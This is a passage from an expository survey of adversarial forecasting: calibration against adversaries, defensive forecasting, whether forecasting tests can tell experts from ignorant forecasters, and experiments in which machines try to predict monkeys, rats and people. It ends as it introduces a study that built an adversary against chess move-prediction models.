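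Qiao and Zheng avoid this problem by using the calibration distance, the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated in hindsight. They proved that some randomised forecaster keeps the expected distance to about √T. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues then found a simple deterministic forecaster whose distance is at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence, even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the symbol.

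The proof uses an imaginary forecaster who can wait for the outcome. Before each round, this forecaster picks two neighbouring values with suitable balances, as in the randomised method. After seeing the symbol, they announce whichever value is closer to it. This always moves the chosen value's balance towards zero and can overshoot by at most 1, so every balance stays between -1 and 1.

The real forecaster cannot wait, so they announce either of the two values, which is never more than one grid step from the imaginary forecaster's choice. With √T steps in the grid, these differences add up to at most √T. The imaginary forecaster's calibration error is at most √T + 1.

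The forecaster plays 100 rounds against the threshold adversary, with forecasts in steps of 10 points. It can start with the pair 40% and 50% and say 40%. The adversary outputs a 1, and the imaginary forecaster says 50%. There is now half a 1 too many at 50%, so the next pair can be 50% and 60%. The forecaster says 50%, the adversary outputs a 0, and the imaginary forecaster says 50% again. This brings the balance at 50% back to zero, and the two rounds can repeat.

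Over 100 rounds, the forecasts alternate between 40% and 50% while the symbols alternate between 1 and 0. The calibration error is 55, but the calibration distance is at most 5, because raising the 50 forecasts of 40% to 50%, a change of 0.1 each, would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated.

Whether this counts as success depends on how people use the forecasts. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is 50% or more would carry it on every dry day and get wet on every rainy one. Ji and Gu note that this looser kind of calibration is the relevant kind when people respond smoothly to forecasts. For example, a shop that orders slightly more umbrellas when the forecast is slightly higher would order nearly the same number every day, and it rains on half of those days.

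Qiao and Zheng show that a forecaster who knows the symbols are fair coin tosses can keep the expected distance far below √T, even though the number of heads in 1,000 tosses typically differs from 500 by about 16. The forecaster starts by saying 50%, then leans slightly above or below it to make up for past imbalances. The expected distance then grows only as a power of the logarithm of T. They also proved a lower bound of about T^(1/3), using an adversary who stops tossing once the error is large and then repeats a single symbol.

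Ji and Gu raised the lower bound to the order of √T by using a biased coin. Their adversary tracks how far the number of 1s exceeds the sum of the forecasts, and makes a 1 more likely when this excess is larger. In a game of 900 rounds, an excess of 5 gives a 62.5% chance of a 1, so the forecaster has to forecast more than that to bring the excess back toward zero. An excess of −5 gives a 37.5% chance, and the forecaster has to forecast less than that.

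The forecaster's high forecasts are then too high and the low ones too low, and these errors are too far apart to cancel. If the forecaster does not correct enough, the excess eventually reaches 10 in either direction. From then on, the adversary repeats whichever symbol keeps the excess from shrinking. Over a million rounds, the adversary forces an expected calibration distance of at least about 29, while Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' method guarantees at most 2,001. Both limits grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so they differ only by a constant factor.

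### Forecasts that make themselves true

The threshold adversary works because it makes the event switch from certain to impossible at a forecast of one half. A deterministic forecaster can do much better when the event's probability changes continuously with the forecast.

Suppose a road agency announces every morning the probability that a bridge will be jammed. If it announces 0%, the chance of a jam is 80%. For each additional percentage point in the forecast, enough drivers avoid the bridge to lower that chance by half a percentage point. A forecast of p therefore leads to a jam with probability 0.8 − 0.5p. The forecast is right if p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.8/1.5, or about 53.3%.

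Such a forecast is called a fixed point, because the response to it equals the forecast. If the agency says 53.3% every day, jams happen on about 53.3% of days, so the forecast is calibrated. If the agency ignores the drivers' reaction and says 80%, jams happen on only 40% of days. Changing the forecast to 40% leads to jams on 60% of days, and changing it to 60% leads to jams on 50%. Each correction halves the forecast's distance from 53.3%.

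Correcting the forecast in this way does not always work. If a forecast of p makes the chance of a jam 1 − p, a forecast of 80% leads to jams on 20% of days, and a forecast of 20% leads to jams on 80%, so the agency would alternate between the two forever. There is still a fixed point at 50%, where the forecast matches the frequency of jams.

If the true chance of an event changes without jumps as the forecast rises, at least one forecast will match the true chance it produces. This forecast is called a fixed point. It must exist because the true chance cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some point from 0% to 100%. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used this idea to argue that public forecasts can be correct even when people react to them. Simon's example was an election forecast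 that changes how people vote.

Under the threshold response, the true probability is above the forecast when the forecast is low and below it when the forecast is high. The switch is a jump at one half, so the two are never equal. In Leong's example, the true probability is half the forecast, so the two would match at a forecast of 0%. Omega prevents this by making the true probability 100% when the forecast is 0%.

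A commenter on Leong's post notes that computable functions of a real number are continuous, so any response that Omega can compute from an exact probability has a fixed point. As with Belot's computable priors, better and better approximations of a forecast may never show whether it is below one half. But this does not help a forecaster who announces "50%" or another number that can be written out in full, because Omega can then compute discontinuous responses.

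A continuous response can also be so steep that the fixed point is hard to use. Suppose the chance of the event falls evenly from 100% at a forecast of 49% to 0% at a forecast of 51%. The fixed point is 50%, but a forecast of 50.5% lowers the chance to 25%.

### Defensive forecasting

The road agency can find the fixed point only if it knows how drivers will respond. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer removed this requirement in *Defensive forecasting*. Their forecaster needs to know only how an imaginary bettor, called Skeptic, will bet against the forecasts.

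Skeptic can buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if the next symbol is a 1, and the forecast is the price of a ticket. Before the forecaster sets the price, Skeptic announces how many tickets he will buy at each possible price, where a negative number means he sells. If this number changes continuously with the price, the forecaster can always prevent Skeptic from making a profit.

If there is a price at which Skeptic neither buys nor sells tickets, the forecaster announces it and Skeptic makes no bet. Otherwise, Skeptic either buys at every price or sells at every price. If he always buys, the forecaster says 100%, and Skeptic pays $1 for tickets that pay at most $1. If he always sells, the forecaster says 0%, and Skeptic gives the tickets away. Takemura first obtained this result in 2004, and *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a more general version for games with more than two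 outcomes.

To use this for calibration, the forecaster imagines a Skeptic who would get rich by betting if the forecasts were badly calibrated. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* applies the same idea to other laws of probability. If an explicit betting strategy makes the Skeptic rich whenever a law fails, the forecaster can play against that strategy and make the law hold.

One suitable Skeptic buys tickets when the price is near past forecasts that were followed by too many 1s, and sells when it is near those followed by too few. Suppose earlier forecasts of 40% and 60% were followed by a 1 and a 0, giving errors of +0.6 and −0.6. Skeptic gives each past error full weight at the same price, half weight 10 points away and no weight 20 or more points away. At 50%, both errors get half weight and cancel, so Skeptic doesn't bet and the forecaster can say 50%.

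If a threshold adversary chooses the symbols, it outputs a 0, which adds an error of −0.5 at 50%. The errors now cancel at about 44.1%. If the forecaster gives that probability, the adversary outputs a 1. The forecaster does not need to know the adversary's rule. Skeptic makes no profit, but the adversary makes each forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

A different bettor buys a ticket whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. Against the threshold adversary, this bettor gains at least 50 cents every round. The forecaster has no safe price because the bettor switches abruptly from buying to selling, like the trader that the definition of a logical inductor rules out. Defensive forecasting protects only against bettors whose bets change continuously with the price.

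Sham Kakade and Dean Foster used continuity similarly in 2004 to define weak calibration. They give each round a weight that changes continuously with the forecast, instead of sorting the rounds into separate groups, and require the weighted errors to average to zero. A round with a forecast of 49% therefore counts almost the same as one with a forecast of 51%. A deterministic forecaster can achieve this, even against the threshold adversary, because the errors just below one half and those just above it largely cancel. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) calls such forecasts "leaky" because the forecaster stays calibrated in this looser sense even if the adversary sees each forecast before moving.

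A weakly calibrated forecaster can become approximately calibrated in the ordinary sense by adding a little randomness. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) describes Kakade and Foster's method as "almost deterministic". The forecaster computes a forecast without randomness, then rounds it at random to a nearby grid value. For example, 44.1% becomes 40% with probability 59% and 50% with probability 41%, so the average is still 44.1%.

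The chance of announcing each grid value then changes continuously with the computed forecast, so the average bets of a bettor whose bets jump at one half also change continuously. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) similarly derives its randomised method from the continuous one by blurring Skeptic's bets. As with Foster and Vohra's method, the adversary must choose the symbol without seeing the rounded forecast.

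A safe price is easy to find when there are only two possible outcomes. If Skeptic buys at one price and sells at another, the forecaster can test the price halfway between them and keep the half where Skeptic switches between buying and selling. Twenty such steps narrow the range to less than one ten-thousandth of a cent. The search may become much harder when there are many possible outcomes. In *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, Hazan and Kakade (2012) prove that an efficient method for weak calibration in general would also give an efficient way to find approximate Nash equilibria, and they doubt that such a way exists.

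Defensive forecasting can also keep regret low. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, shows that it matches the guarantee of a leading method for combining experts' forecasts. It also works when the experts' advice depends on the forecaster's own prediction (they "second-guess" the forecaster). For example, an expert might always recommend a probability halfway between the forecaster's and 100%.

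Vovk assumes this dependence is continuous, which rules out an expert who says 100% whenever the forecast is below one half and 0% otherwise. Against the threshold adversary, that expert would be right in every round and the forecaster's regret would keep growing.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) is a tutorial that brings these techniques together. It describes defensive forecasting as making predictions by correcting past mistakes rather than by foreseeing what will happen, and shows how one general algorithm can achieve many kinds of calibration.

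They also connect it to outcome indistinguishability, a standard proposed by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2021. Forecasts meet this standard if none of a chosen set of tests can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities. A deterministic forecaster facing the threshold adversary would fail a test that checks whether the event happened whenever the forecast was below one half. If all the tests change continuously with the forecast, a deterministic forecaster can pass them even while predicting every symbol wrong.

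## What passing a forecasting test shows

Good calibration does not show that a forecaster knows the process that produces the symbols, because a forecaster can stay calibrated without knowing anything about it. Calibration may be a poor test, and economists have looked for a better one. They usually describe the problem as a game between a tester, Alice, and a self-proclaimed expert, Bob.

If Bob is a true expert, he knows the probability of the next symbol after every history and reports it honestly. If he is ignorant, he knows nothing about the process, but he knows how Alice will test him and chooses his forecasts to pass. Alice also knows nothing about the process and cannot tell whether Bob is an expert.

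A test is a rule, fixed in advance, that takes the record of forecasts and outcomes and returns "pass" or "fail". It should rarely fail a true expert. Alice may require, for example, that anyone who reports the true probabilities passes with probability at least 95%, whatever process generates the outcomes. This requirement has to cover fair coin tosses, because someone who says 50% before every toss knows all there is to know about them.

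Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that calibration shares its weakness with every test that ends after a fixed number of rounds and passes true experts with probability at least 95%. For each such test, some randomised forecasting method passes with probability at least 95% on every sequence, without any knowledge of the process generating it.

### Passing without knowledge

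Some tests are so weak that Bob can pass them without randomising. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes one that compares the average forecast with the share of 1s. Suppose Alice fails Bob if the two differ by 5 percentage points or more after 1,000 rounds. By Hoeffding's inequality, a true expert fails this test with probability below 1.4%.

Bob, who has no idea what comes next, says 50% in the first round. After that he says 100% whenever his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of 1s, and 0% whenever they add up to more. If the first symbol is a 1, his total is 0.5 too low, so he says 100%. Another 1 leaves his total 0.5 too low, and a 0 makes it 0.5 too high. The gap never exceeds 0.5, so after 1,000 rounds his average forecast differs from the actual percentage of 1s by only 0.05 percentage points, even if he said 100% before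 many of the 0s.

Other tests do catch every deterministic forecaster. Suppose Alice fails Bob only if the symbol he thought less likely occurs in all ten rounds. When he forecasts 50%, 1 counts as the less likely symbol. The less likely symbol never has a probability above one half, so a true expert fails with probability at most 1/1,024. If Bob is deterministic, he is certain to fail on his own contrary sequence.

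Bob can escape by tossing a private coin each round to choose between saying 40% and 60%. Whatever the sequence, each symbol has an even chance of being the one he called less likely. He fails with probability 1/1,024, which is also the limit for the expert.

### The minimax argument

Sandroni's proof covers all tests of this kind. It treats each test as a game in which Nature chooses a sequence and Bob chooses a forecasting rule. Both players may randomise, and Bob wins if he passes the test.

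Suppose first that Bob knows the probability of Nature choosing each sequence. He can then work out the probability of each symbol after each history. For example, if Nature chooses 00, 01 or 11 with probability 1/3 each, the first symbol is a 1 with probability 1/3. After a 0, the second symbol is a 1 with probability 1/2, and after a 1 it is always a 1. If Bob reports these numbers, he is reporting the true probabilities of a process, so by Alice's requirement he passes with probability at least 95%.

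Bob therefore has a good reply to every strategy of Nature's. As in Hart's proof about calibration, the minimax theorem then gives him a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them. Nature's strategies include choosing any single sequence with certainty, so Bob passes with probability at least 95% on every sequence. Sandroni uses Fan's extension of the theorem because Bob can choose from infinitely many forecasts.

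An ignorant forecaster can pass Alice's test because she promised to be fair to every expert. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that Bob is a true expert or an ignorant forecaster using this strategy. Either would pass at least 95% of the time, so a pass can raise her probability that he is an expert from 50% to at most about 51%. She still learns something from a fail, because a forecaster who reports the true probabilities seldom fails. But she cannot conclude from a pass that Bob knows the process unless she has some other reason to think he was not choosing his forecasts to pass the test.

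### More data and longer forecasts

Alice might hope to do better with unlimited data. Olszewski and Sandroni let her watch for as long as she likes and fail Bob at any point. Bob must also give her a complete theory before the first round, with a forecast for every possible history.

They show that this does not help if the test is "future-independent". Under such a test, if Alice rejects a theory today, she must reject every theory that has given the same forecasts up to today. She may not reject Bob today because of the forecast his theory gives for the day after tomorrow if it rains tomorrow. If a test of this kind passes true experts with probability at least 95%, an ignorant Bob can pass with a probability as close to 95% as he likes. Shmaya proved a related result in 2008 for tests that use only the outcomes and the forecasts Bob actually made. An ignorant forecaster can pass any such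 test that meets a mild technical condition, even over infinitely many rounds.

Larger penalties do not deter ignorant forecasters either. Suppose Bob loses 100 if Alice ever rejects his theory, and the test rejects a true theory with probability at most 1%. A true expert accepts these terms for a payment of 1. An ignorant Bob can keep his chance of rejection as close to 1% as he likes, so he accepts for any payment above 1, even if he assumes the worst about the data.

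Bob needs to know the test, or at least the odds that Alice will choose each of several tests. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single strategy guarantees him some fixed chance above zero of passing each future-independent test that true experts pass at least half the time. A good score on a test that Bob could not have anticipated can therefore be evidence that he knows something.

### Demanding a theory in advance

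A tester can catch an ignorant forecaster if she is allowed to use his forecasts about the distant future. *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) gave the first test that always passes a true expert but that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing.

Their test gives each theory a set of infinite sequences on which it passes. The theory must give this set a probability of 1, but the set must be small, meaning that the second player in Belot's game could always keep the sequence out of it, though perhaps not by following a program. For the theory that each symbol is independently a 1 with probability 70%, the set could contain all sequences in which the share of 1s tends to 70%. The second player can keep the sequence out by adding enough 0s on each turn to bring the share of 1s below 10%.

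Giving each theory a small set is not enough, because Bob may pick his theory at random. Dekel and Feinberg therefore use an uncountable collection of sequences that shares only countably many members with any small set. They remove this collection from every theory's set, except for the sequences to which that theory gives positive probability. A true expert is still just as likely to pass, because the removed sequences have probability zero under his theory.

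Bob now passes on a sequence from the special collection only if he picks a theory that gives that entire infinite sequence a positive probability. Whatever odds he uses to pick the theory, he has a chance of doing this for only countably many sequences, and he is certain to fail on the uncountably many others.

Nobody could run this test as it stands. The proof that the special collection exists relies on the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni removed this assumption in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). Alice also can never declare a pass after finitely many rounds. She can reject bad theories in finite time, but only if she accepts a small risk of rejecting a true one.

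Requiring a complete theory also excludes some people who may know a good deal. Dekel and Feinberg mention a forecaster who feels in their bones each day what tomorrow's weather will be. This forecaster has no theory to submit, so the test cannot examine them, however good their daily forecasts are.

### Comparing two forecasters

Suppose Alice has two forecasters and knows that one of them is a true expert. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that she can find out which with a simple comparison. For each forecaster, she multiplies together the probabilities that forecaster gave to the symbols that occurred. She then chooses the forecaster with the larger product, which is also the one with the lower total log loss.

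Suppose each day's chance of rain is either 90% or 10%, decided by a fair coin toss that Carol sees and Bob does not. Given what Bob knows, the chance of rain is 50% every day, so if he always forecasts 50%, he is reporting a true probability. Any test that looks only at Bob's forecasts and usually passes true experts must usually pass him too. But Carol forecasts 90% or 10% according to the coin, and her log loss averages about 0.47 bits a day, while Bob's is 1 bit. After 20 days, the product of the probabilities she gave to the actual outcomes is typically more than a thousand times larger than his.

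Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute the contrast with Sandroni's theorem to the presence of an informed rival. When Bob is tested alone, Nature's choice among several processes amounts to one combined process, and he can pass by reporting its probabilities. Those probabilities are no longer good enough when he is tested against a rival who knows which process Nature chose.

Bob cannot get around this with clever forecasts. Under the true process, the ratio of his product to Carol's averages at most 1, so the chance that his product is at least 100 times hers is at most 1%. For any desired reliability, Al-Najjar and Weinstein also give a number of rounds that is enough for every process. Bob is unlikely to win unless his forecasts are close to the truth in all but a limited number of rounds, in which case Alice loses little by trusting him.

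Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, compare forecasters by a stricter kind of calibration. They group the rounds by the ranges that both forecasters' forecasts fall in. Suppose that on 200 days Carol's forecast was between 40% and 50% and Bob's was between 70% and 80%. If it rained on 90 of those days, the frequency was 45%, which fits Carol's forecasts but not Bob's. Bob may still be calibrated over all the days on which he forecast 70% to 80%, because it may have rained often enough on the other days to make up for these. Grouping by both forecasts prevents his errors from cancelling out in this way.

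A true expert always passes this test in the long run, whatever the other forecasters predict. An ignorant forecaster fails for all but a small set of true processes, in Dekel and Feinberg's sense of small. Feinberg and Stewart, unlike Al-Najjar and Weinstein, give no single number of rounds that is enough in every case.

Both methods show less when no forecaster is an expert. The comparison of products still produces a winner, even if both forecasters are ignorant. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version in which two ignorant forecasters cannot both pass, except on a small set of sequences, but it also fails some true experts whose probabilities lie very close to the edge of a range. It assumes that the forecasters randomise independently, since two who coordinate their random choices can pass together. One ignorant forecaster can still pass alone if he knows the strategies of all the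 others.

### Forecasters with limited computing power

The minimax theorem shows that Bob's strategy exists, but not that he could carry it out. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2006) study the case where Bob's computing time is limited.

Their first result uses one forecaster's contrary sequence, which a tester with somewhat more computing time than that forecaster can work out. The tester fails a forecaster only if this exact sequence occurs and the forecaster being tested gave it a total probability below 5%. A true expert fails with probability below 5%, because a true expert's probabilities are correct. But the forecaster the sequence was built to defeat fails whenever it occurs, provided it is long enough.

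This test needs more computing power than Bob has, but Fortnow and Vohra's second test needs very little. Alice reads the symbols as a code for a whole number followed by a list of other numbers, such as 8,051 followed by 97 and 83. She fails Bob if the list gives the prime factors of the first number and he gave that list a probability below 5% after seeing the first number, and she passes him otherwise.

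To be sure of passing on every sequence, Bob must give the correct factors a probability of at least 5% for every number. Anyone could then factor a number by feeding it to his program and drawing the following symbols at random with the probabilities he forecasts. Each attempt would have at least a 5% chance of finding the factors, so 100 attempts would succeed with a probability above 99%. Computer scientists think that no ordinary computer can factor large numbers quickly, and many encryption systems depend on this. Alice only has to multiply the listed numbers and check that they are prime, which is easy.

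A third test is just as quick to run, but to pass it without knowing how the sequence is generated, a forecaster would have to solve problems that computer scientists believe are even harder. Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting methods.

That conclusion is too strong for the common tests. For example, Bob needs little computing power to stay calibrated. He risks failing the hard tests only if Nature might output the answers to hard problems.

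Someone can also understand a process perfectly and still fail a forecasting test. Suppose a process picks two large primes at random and prints their product, followed by the primes. Given the product, the true probability of the correct factors is 1. But someone who knows this rule exactly may still be unable to factor the product. They then can't report that probability, and they fail the test just as someone who doesn't know the rule would.

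### When good forecasts are evidence

Alice can also drop the requirement that her test be fair to experts on every possible process. Suppose she knows that the true probability of a 1 is always either below 30% or above 70%, and requires Bob's forecasts to stay within those ranges. Every forecast then favours one symbol, and she passes him if the favoured symbol occurs in at least 600 of 1,000 rounds. By Hoeffding's inequality, a true expert's chance of failing is at most about two in a billion.

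An ignorant Bob cannot match this. If the symbols were fair coin tosses, he would pass with a probability of at most about two in a billion, however he chose his forecasts. Coin tosses make all sequences equally likely, so the same limit applies to his average chance over all sequences, and on some sequences his chance is no higher. The minimax argument fails because a mixture of permitted processes can have a true probability of 50%, which Bob is not allowed to report. If Alice knew instead that the probability was always between 20% and 80%, every mixture would stay in that range, and an ignorant Bob could again pass.

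Pomatto (2021) identifies exactly which sets of permitted processes allow a tester to separate informed forecasters from ignorant ones. The best tests compare the probability the forecaster assigned to the data with the probability assigned by a hypothetical outsider with a prior over the permitted processes.

*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) restricts theories to processes in which the order of the symbols does not affect their probability, as in Carnap's logic. It constructs a round-by-round test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing, but the test needs unlimited data. A mixture of such processes is another process of the same kind, so the minimax argument still applies to any fixed number of rounds. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) restricts Bob to theories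 whose unknown quantities he could learn from data. He must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and Alice tests that prediction.

Even without such restrictions, Alice can test for accuracy instead of calibration. She can require Bob to guess 900 of 1,000 symbols correctly, which no ignorant forecaster can guarantee. Even a true expert on coin tosses would almost certainly fail this test, so it is not fair to all experts, and Sandroni's theorem does not apply to it.

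Alice can infer from an accurate record that Bob's method suits the sequence so far, but not that he knew the process before he began. For example, Bob could start out knowing nothing about the process and still make only one error on 111... by using the majority rule.

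## Experiments with people, animals and trained models

No predictor can be right more than half the time, on average, against someone who tosses a fair coin for every choice. Since the 1950s, experimenters have tested how unpredictable people and animals can be without a coin by having them play against machines that try to predict their next choice. In these experiments the person or animal is the adversary.

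### Penny-matching machines

In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a machine that played matching pennies by looking for patterns in its opponent's choices. His colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version and described it in a 1953 memo. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) explains the rules. The machine secretly guesses whether the person will move a lever left or right. It scores a point if it guesses correctly, and the person scores a point if it doesn't.

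Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether the person had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had switched sides between them. For each situation, it recorded whether the person then switched or stayed. If the person had reacted the same way the last two times the situation arose, the machine predicted that they would do so again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

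A player who knows this rule can win three quarters of the rounds. In each of the eight situations, the player alternates between repeating their last reaction and doing the opposite. When they repeat it, the machine is guessing at random, so they win half the time. The machine has then recorded the same reaction twice and predicts it again, so the player always wins by doing the opposite. But it is hard to keep track of all eight situations in one's head.

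Boing Boing calls the game very difficult to beat, though that is an impression rather than a measured result. If such a machine wins clearly more than half of a long series of rounds, the person's choices must contain patterns it can detect. If it wins only half, the choices may still contain patterns it was not designed to detect. The same limitation applies to the later experiments with animals.

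### Monkeys

In *Prefrontal cortex and decision making in a mixed-strategy game* (2004), Barraclough, Conroy and Lee studied two rhesus monkeys. As *Prefrontal Contribution to Decision-Making under Free-Choice Conditions* describes, the monkeys played a version of matching pennies against a computer, choosing left or right with their eyes. A monkey earned a reward if it chose the same side as the computer, so the computer tried to predict the monkey's choice and pick the other side.

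*Neural correlates of economic game playing* describes monkeys playing against three computer strategies, each using more of the monkeys' past behaviour than the last. The first used none of it and chose each side half the time. Every way of playing earns the same against this opponent, and the monkeys tended to favour one side.

The second strategy exploited any preference for one side. The monkeys then chose left and right about equally often, but they tended to repeat a choice that had won and switch after one that had lost. Counting lefts and rights would not reveal this pattern, but someone who also knew which rounds the monkey had won could often predict its next choice.

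The third strategy also exploited these links between successive rounds, and the monkeys' choices became less predictable again. Each time, the monkeys mostly dropped the patterns that lost them rewards and kept some of the others. Matching the Nash equilibrium by one measure is therefore weak evidence that an animal is randomising.

According to *Cortical mechanisms for reinforcement learning in competitive games*, a simple reinforcement-learning rule accounts well for the monkeys' departures from the best strategy, so they may not have been reasoning about their opponent. Under such a rule, an animal becomes more likely to repeat choices that were rewarded and less likely to repeat those that were not. During the game, neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, often carried information about the monkey's past choices, the computer's past choices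 and past rewards. A monkey would need this kind of information to learn from earlier rounds, but not to choose at random.

### Rats

In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2014), Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues tested whether an animal would stop basing its choices on past trials altogether if the predictor was strong enough. Their rats chose between a left and a right port, and could earn a reward only if the computer had predicted the other port. Choosing by coin toss would earn a reward in 50% of trials against any computer.

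The rats played against three computer competitors. Competitor 1 checked whether a rat favoured one side after a particular recent history of choices and rewards, and reacted only to a large bias. Competitor 2 made the same check but reacted to any bias. Competitor 3 used boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak trends into one strong prediction. Twelve rats played competitor 1, thirteen played competitor 2 and twelve played competitor 3.

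To compare the competitors, Tervo and colleagues took the choices rats had made against one competitor and replayed them against a stronger one. The table shows how often these choices would have earned a reward.

| Rats' actual opponent | Reward from competitor 1 | Reward from competitor 2 | Reward from competitor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor 1 | 41.6% (actual) | 34.4% | 30.6% |
| Competitor 2 | – | 43.0% (actual) | 35.4% |

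The stronger competitors therefore detected patterns that the weaker ones missed. But rats that actually faced the stronger competitors made choices with fewer patterns, so they earned about as much in their first session as rats that faced competitor 1.

With practice, some rats earned rewards in up to 60% of trials against competitor 1, significantly more than they would have earned by choosing at random. These rats must have learned something about how the computer predicted them. They had learned only part of it, because an adversary who could run the competitor's program would have escaped prediction every time.

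### When the rats stopped learning

A rat that chooses at random should miss a pattern that would earn it more rewards. To test this, Tervo and colleagues secretly changed the task so that every left-left-right sequence earned a reward. Competitor 2 kept running, and a rat that made a choice it failed to predict had a 10% chance of a reward. Repeating the sequence perfectly would earn a reward in at most 33% of trials, while choosing at random would earn one in about 16%.

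The eight rats that had played competitor 2 learned the pattern. By the third session, they earned rewards in about 24% of trials, as often as rats with more than fifteen sessions of training. The sixteen rats that had played competitor 3 reached only 14.5%. Both groups had produced the rewarded sequence by chance about equally often at the start, so a lack of examples to learn from does not by itself explain the difference.

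The rats that had played against competitor 3 might still have been learning, but trying so many possible patterns that they had not yet found the right one. Tervo and colleagues simulated this with reinforcement-learning programs that remembered up to six past steps. The programs matched both the rats' performance against competitor 3 and their poor performance on the hidden pattern only when the researchers removed the feedback from the hidden-pattern task.

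These rats missed an easy pattern, as a predictor that tosses a coin in every round would, and they kept missing it after they stopped playing against competitor 3.

### What changed in the rats' brains

Tervo and colleagues also studied the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain that animals are thought to use to model how a task works. They injected a drug that silences the region for about two hours.

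| Task | Rats | Reward normally | Reward with the region silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden left-left-right pattern | 8 | 25.1% | 16.7% |
| Competitor 2 | 4 | 44.5% | 47.6% |
| Competitor 3 | 6 | about 48% | no detectable change |

With this region silenced, rats that had learned the hidden pattern could no longer use it. Rats playing competitor 2 did better when it was silenced, because their choices became more variable. They had apparently been trying to outguess the computer and leaving patterns in their choices. Silencing the region made no detectable difference against competitor 3, which suggests that the rats had already stopped relying on it.

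The switch seems to depend on the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that release noradrenaline, which affects how other brain cells respond. Tervo and colleagues modified these cells so that a drug could strengthen or weaken their signals to the anterior cingulate cortex. When they strengthened the signals in five rats that had played competitor 2, the rats failed to learn the hidden pattern and earned only 12.7% in the third session. When they weakened the signals in five rats that had played competitor 3, the rats learned the pattern and earned 22.2%.

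These interventions are better evidence for a change in strategy than the rats' choices alone, although the groups were small. They do not prove that the choices were truly random, and Tervo and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can. The average reward against competitor 3 was about 48%, slightly but significantly below the 50% that tossing a coin would earn, so either some bias remained or the brain's way of producing variety is imperfect. An even stronger predictor might exploit the rats' choices further.

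People playing a competitive fox-and-rabbit game also turned to random choice, but after individual losses. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* reports that players who randomised more after losing were less successful against simulated and real opponents. According to the study, randomising can still be a safe default against a strong opponent who would otherwise predict a player's attempts to outguess them.

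### Cancelling a predicted movement

In the experiments described so far, the computer predicted choices from earlier choices. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) used brain activity instead. Their predictor was designed to detect the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that begins before a self-initiated movement.

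In the game described in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, participants waited about two seconds after a green light came on and could then press a button with their foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before the light turned red. In the first phase, the red light came on at random times while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. The experimenters used these recordings to train a computer to detect when a participant was about to move.

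In the second phase, the computer turned the light red when it detected that a participant was about to press the button. In the third, participants knew that the computer was predicting them and tried to move unpredictably.

Participants could still cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun, but only if the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started. Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* that early brain signals of this kind do not necessarily reflect a person's final decision.

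The red light in effect signals that the computer predicts a movement. A participant with enough time left can make this prediction false, like a player in matching pennies who sees the other's coin before turning their own. With less than about 200 milliseconds left before the movement, the participant can no longer use the information. Uithol and Schurger (2016), in *Reckoning the Moment of Reckoning in Spontaneous Voluntary Movement*, describe this as the question of when a movement becomes "ballistic", or impossible to abort even though it has not yet begun.

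The participants cancelled their movements because they saw the red light, and without it they might well have completed them. Their success therefore does not show that they could have escaped a predictor whose forecasts were hidden from them. The computer also made mistakes, and it predicted only whether and when a person would move, not which of several movements they would choose. The experiment therefore measures how late a person can react to a prediction, rather than how well they can produce an unpredictable sequence.

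The same uncertainty matters even when the person wants the computer to predict correctly. Blankertz and colleagues describe a driving-simulator experiment with 18 participants in which a computer looked for early signs of emergency braking in the drivers' brain signals. They estimate that such a system could save about 130 milliseconds, or 3.66 metres of braking distance at 100 kilometres per hour. But the driver might still decide to steer around the obstacle, and the computer would then have braked for no reason.

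### Forcing a chess model into an illegal move

Experimenters can build an adversary against a trained sequence model. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, did this with models that predict the next move in a chess game. They wanted to know whether the models had learned the rules or only patterns common in the games they were trained on.

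They trained 24 models, each with 86 million adjustable numbers, on six collections of legal chess games. Three collections contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games of random legal moves. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the program Stockfish against other programs, and 16 million games between people on the website Lichess. In the standard training, a model receives only lists of moves, such as "e2e4" for a piece moving from e2 to e4, and learns to predict what comes next. It isn't given a board or the rules.

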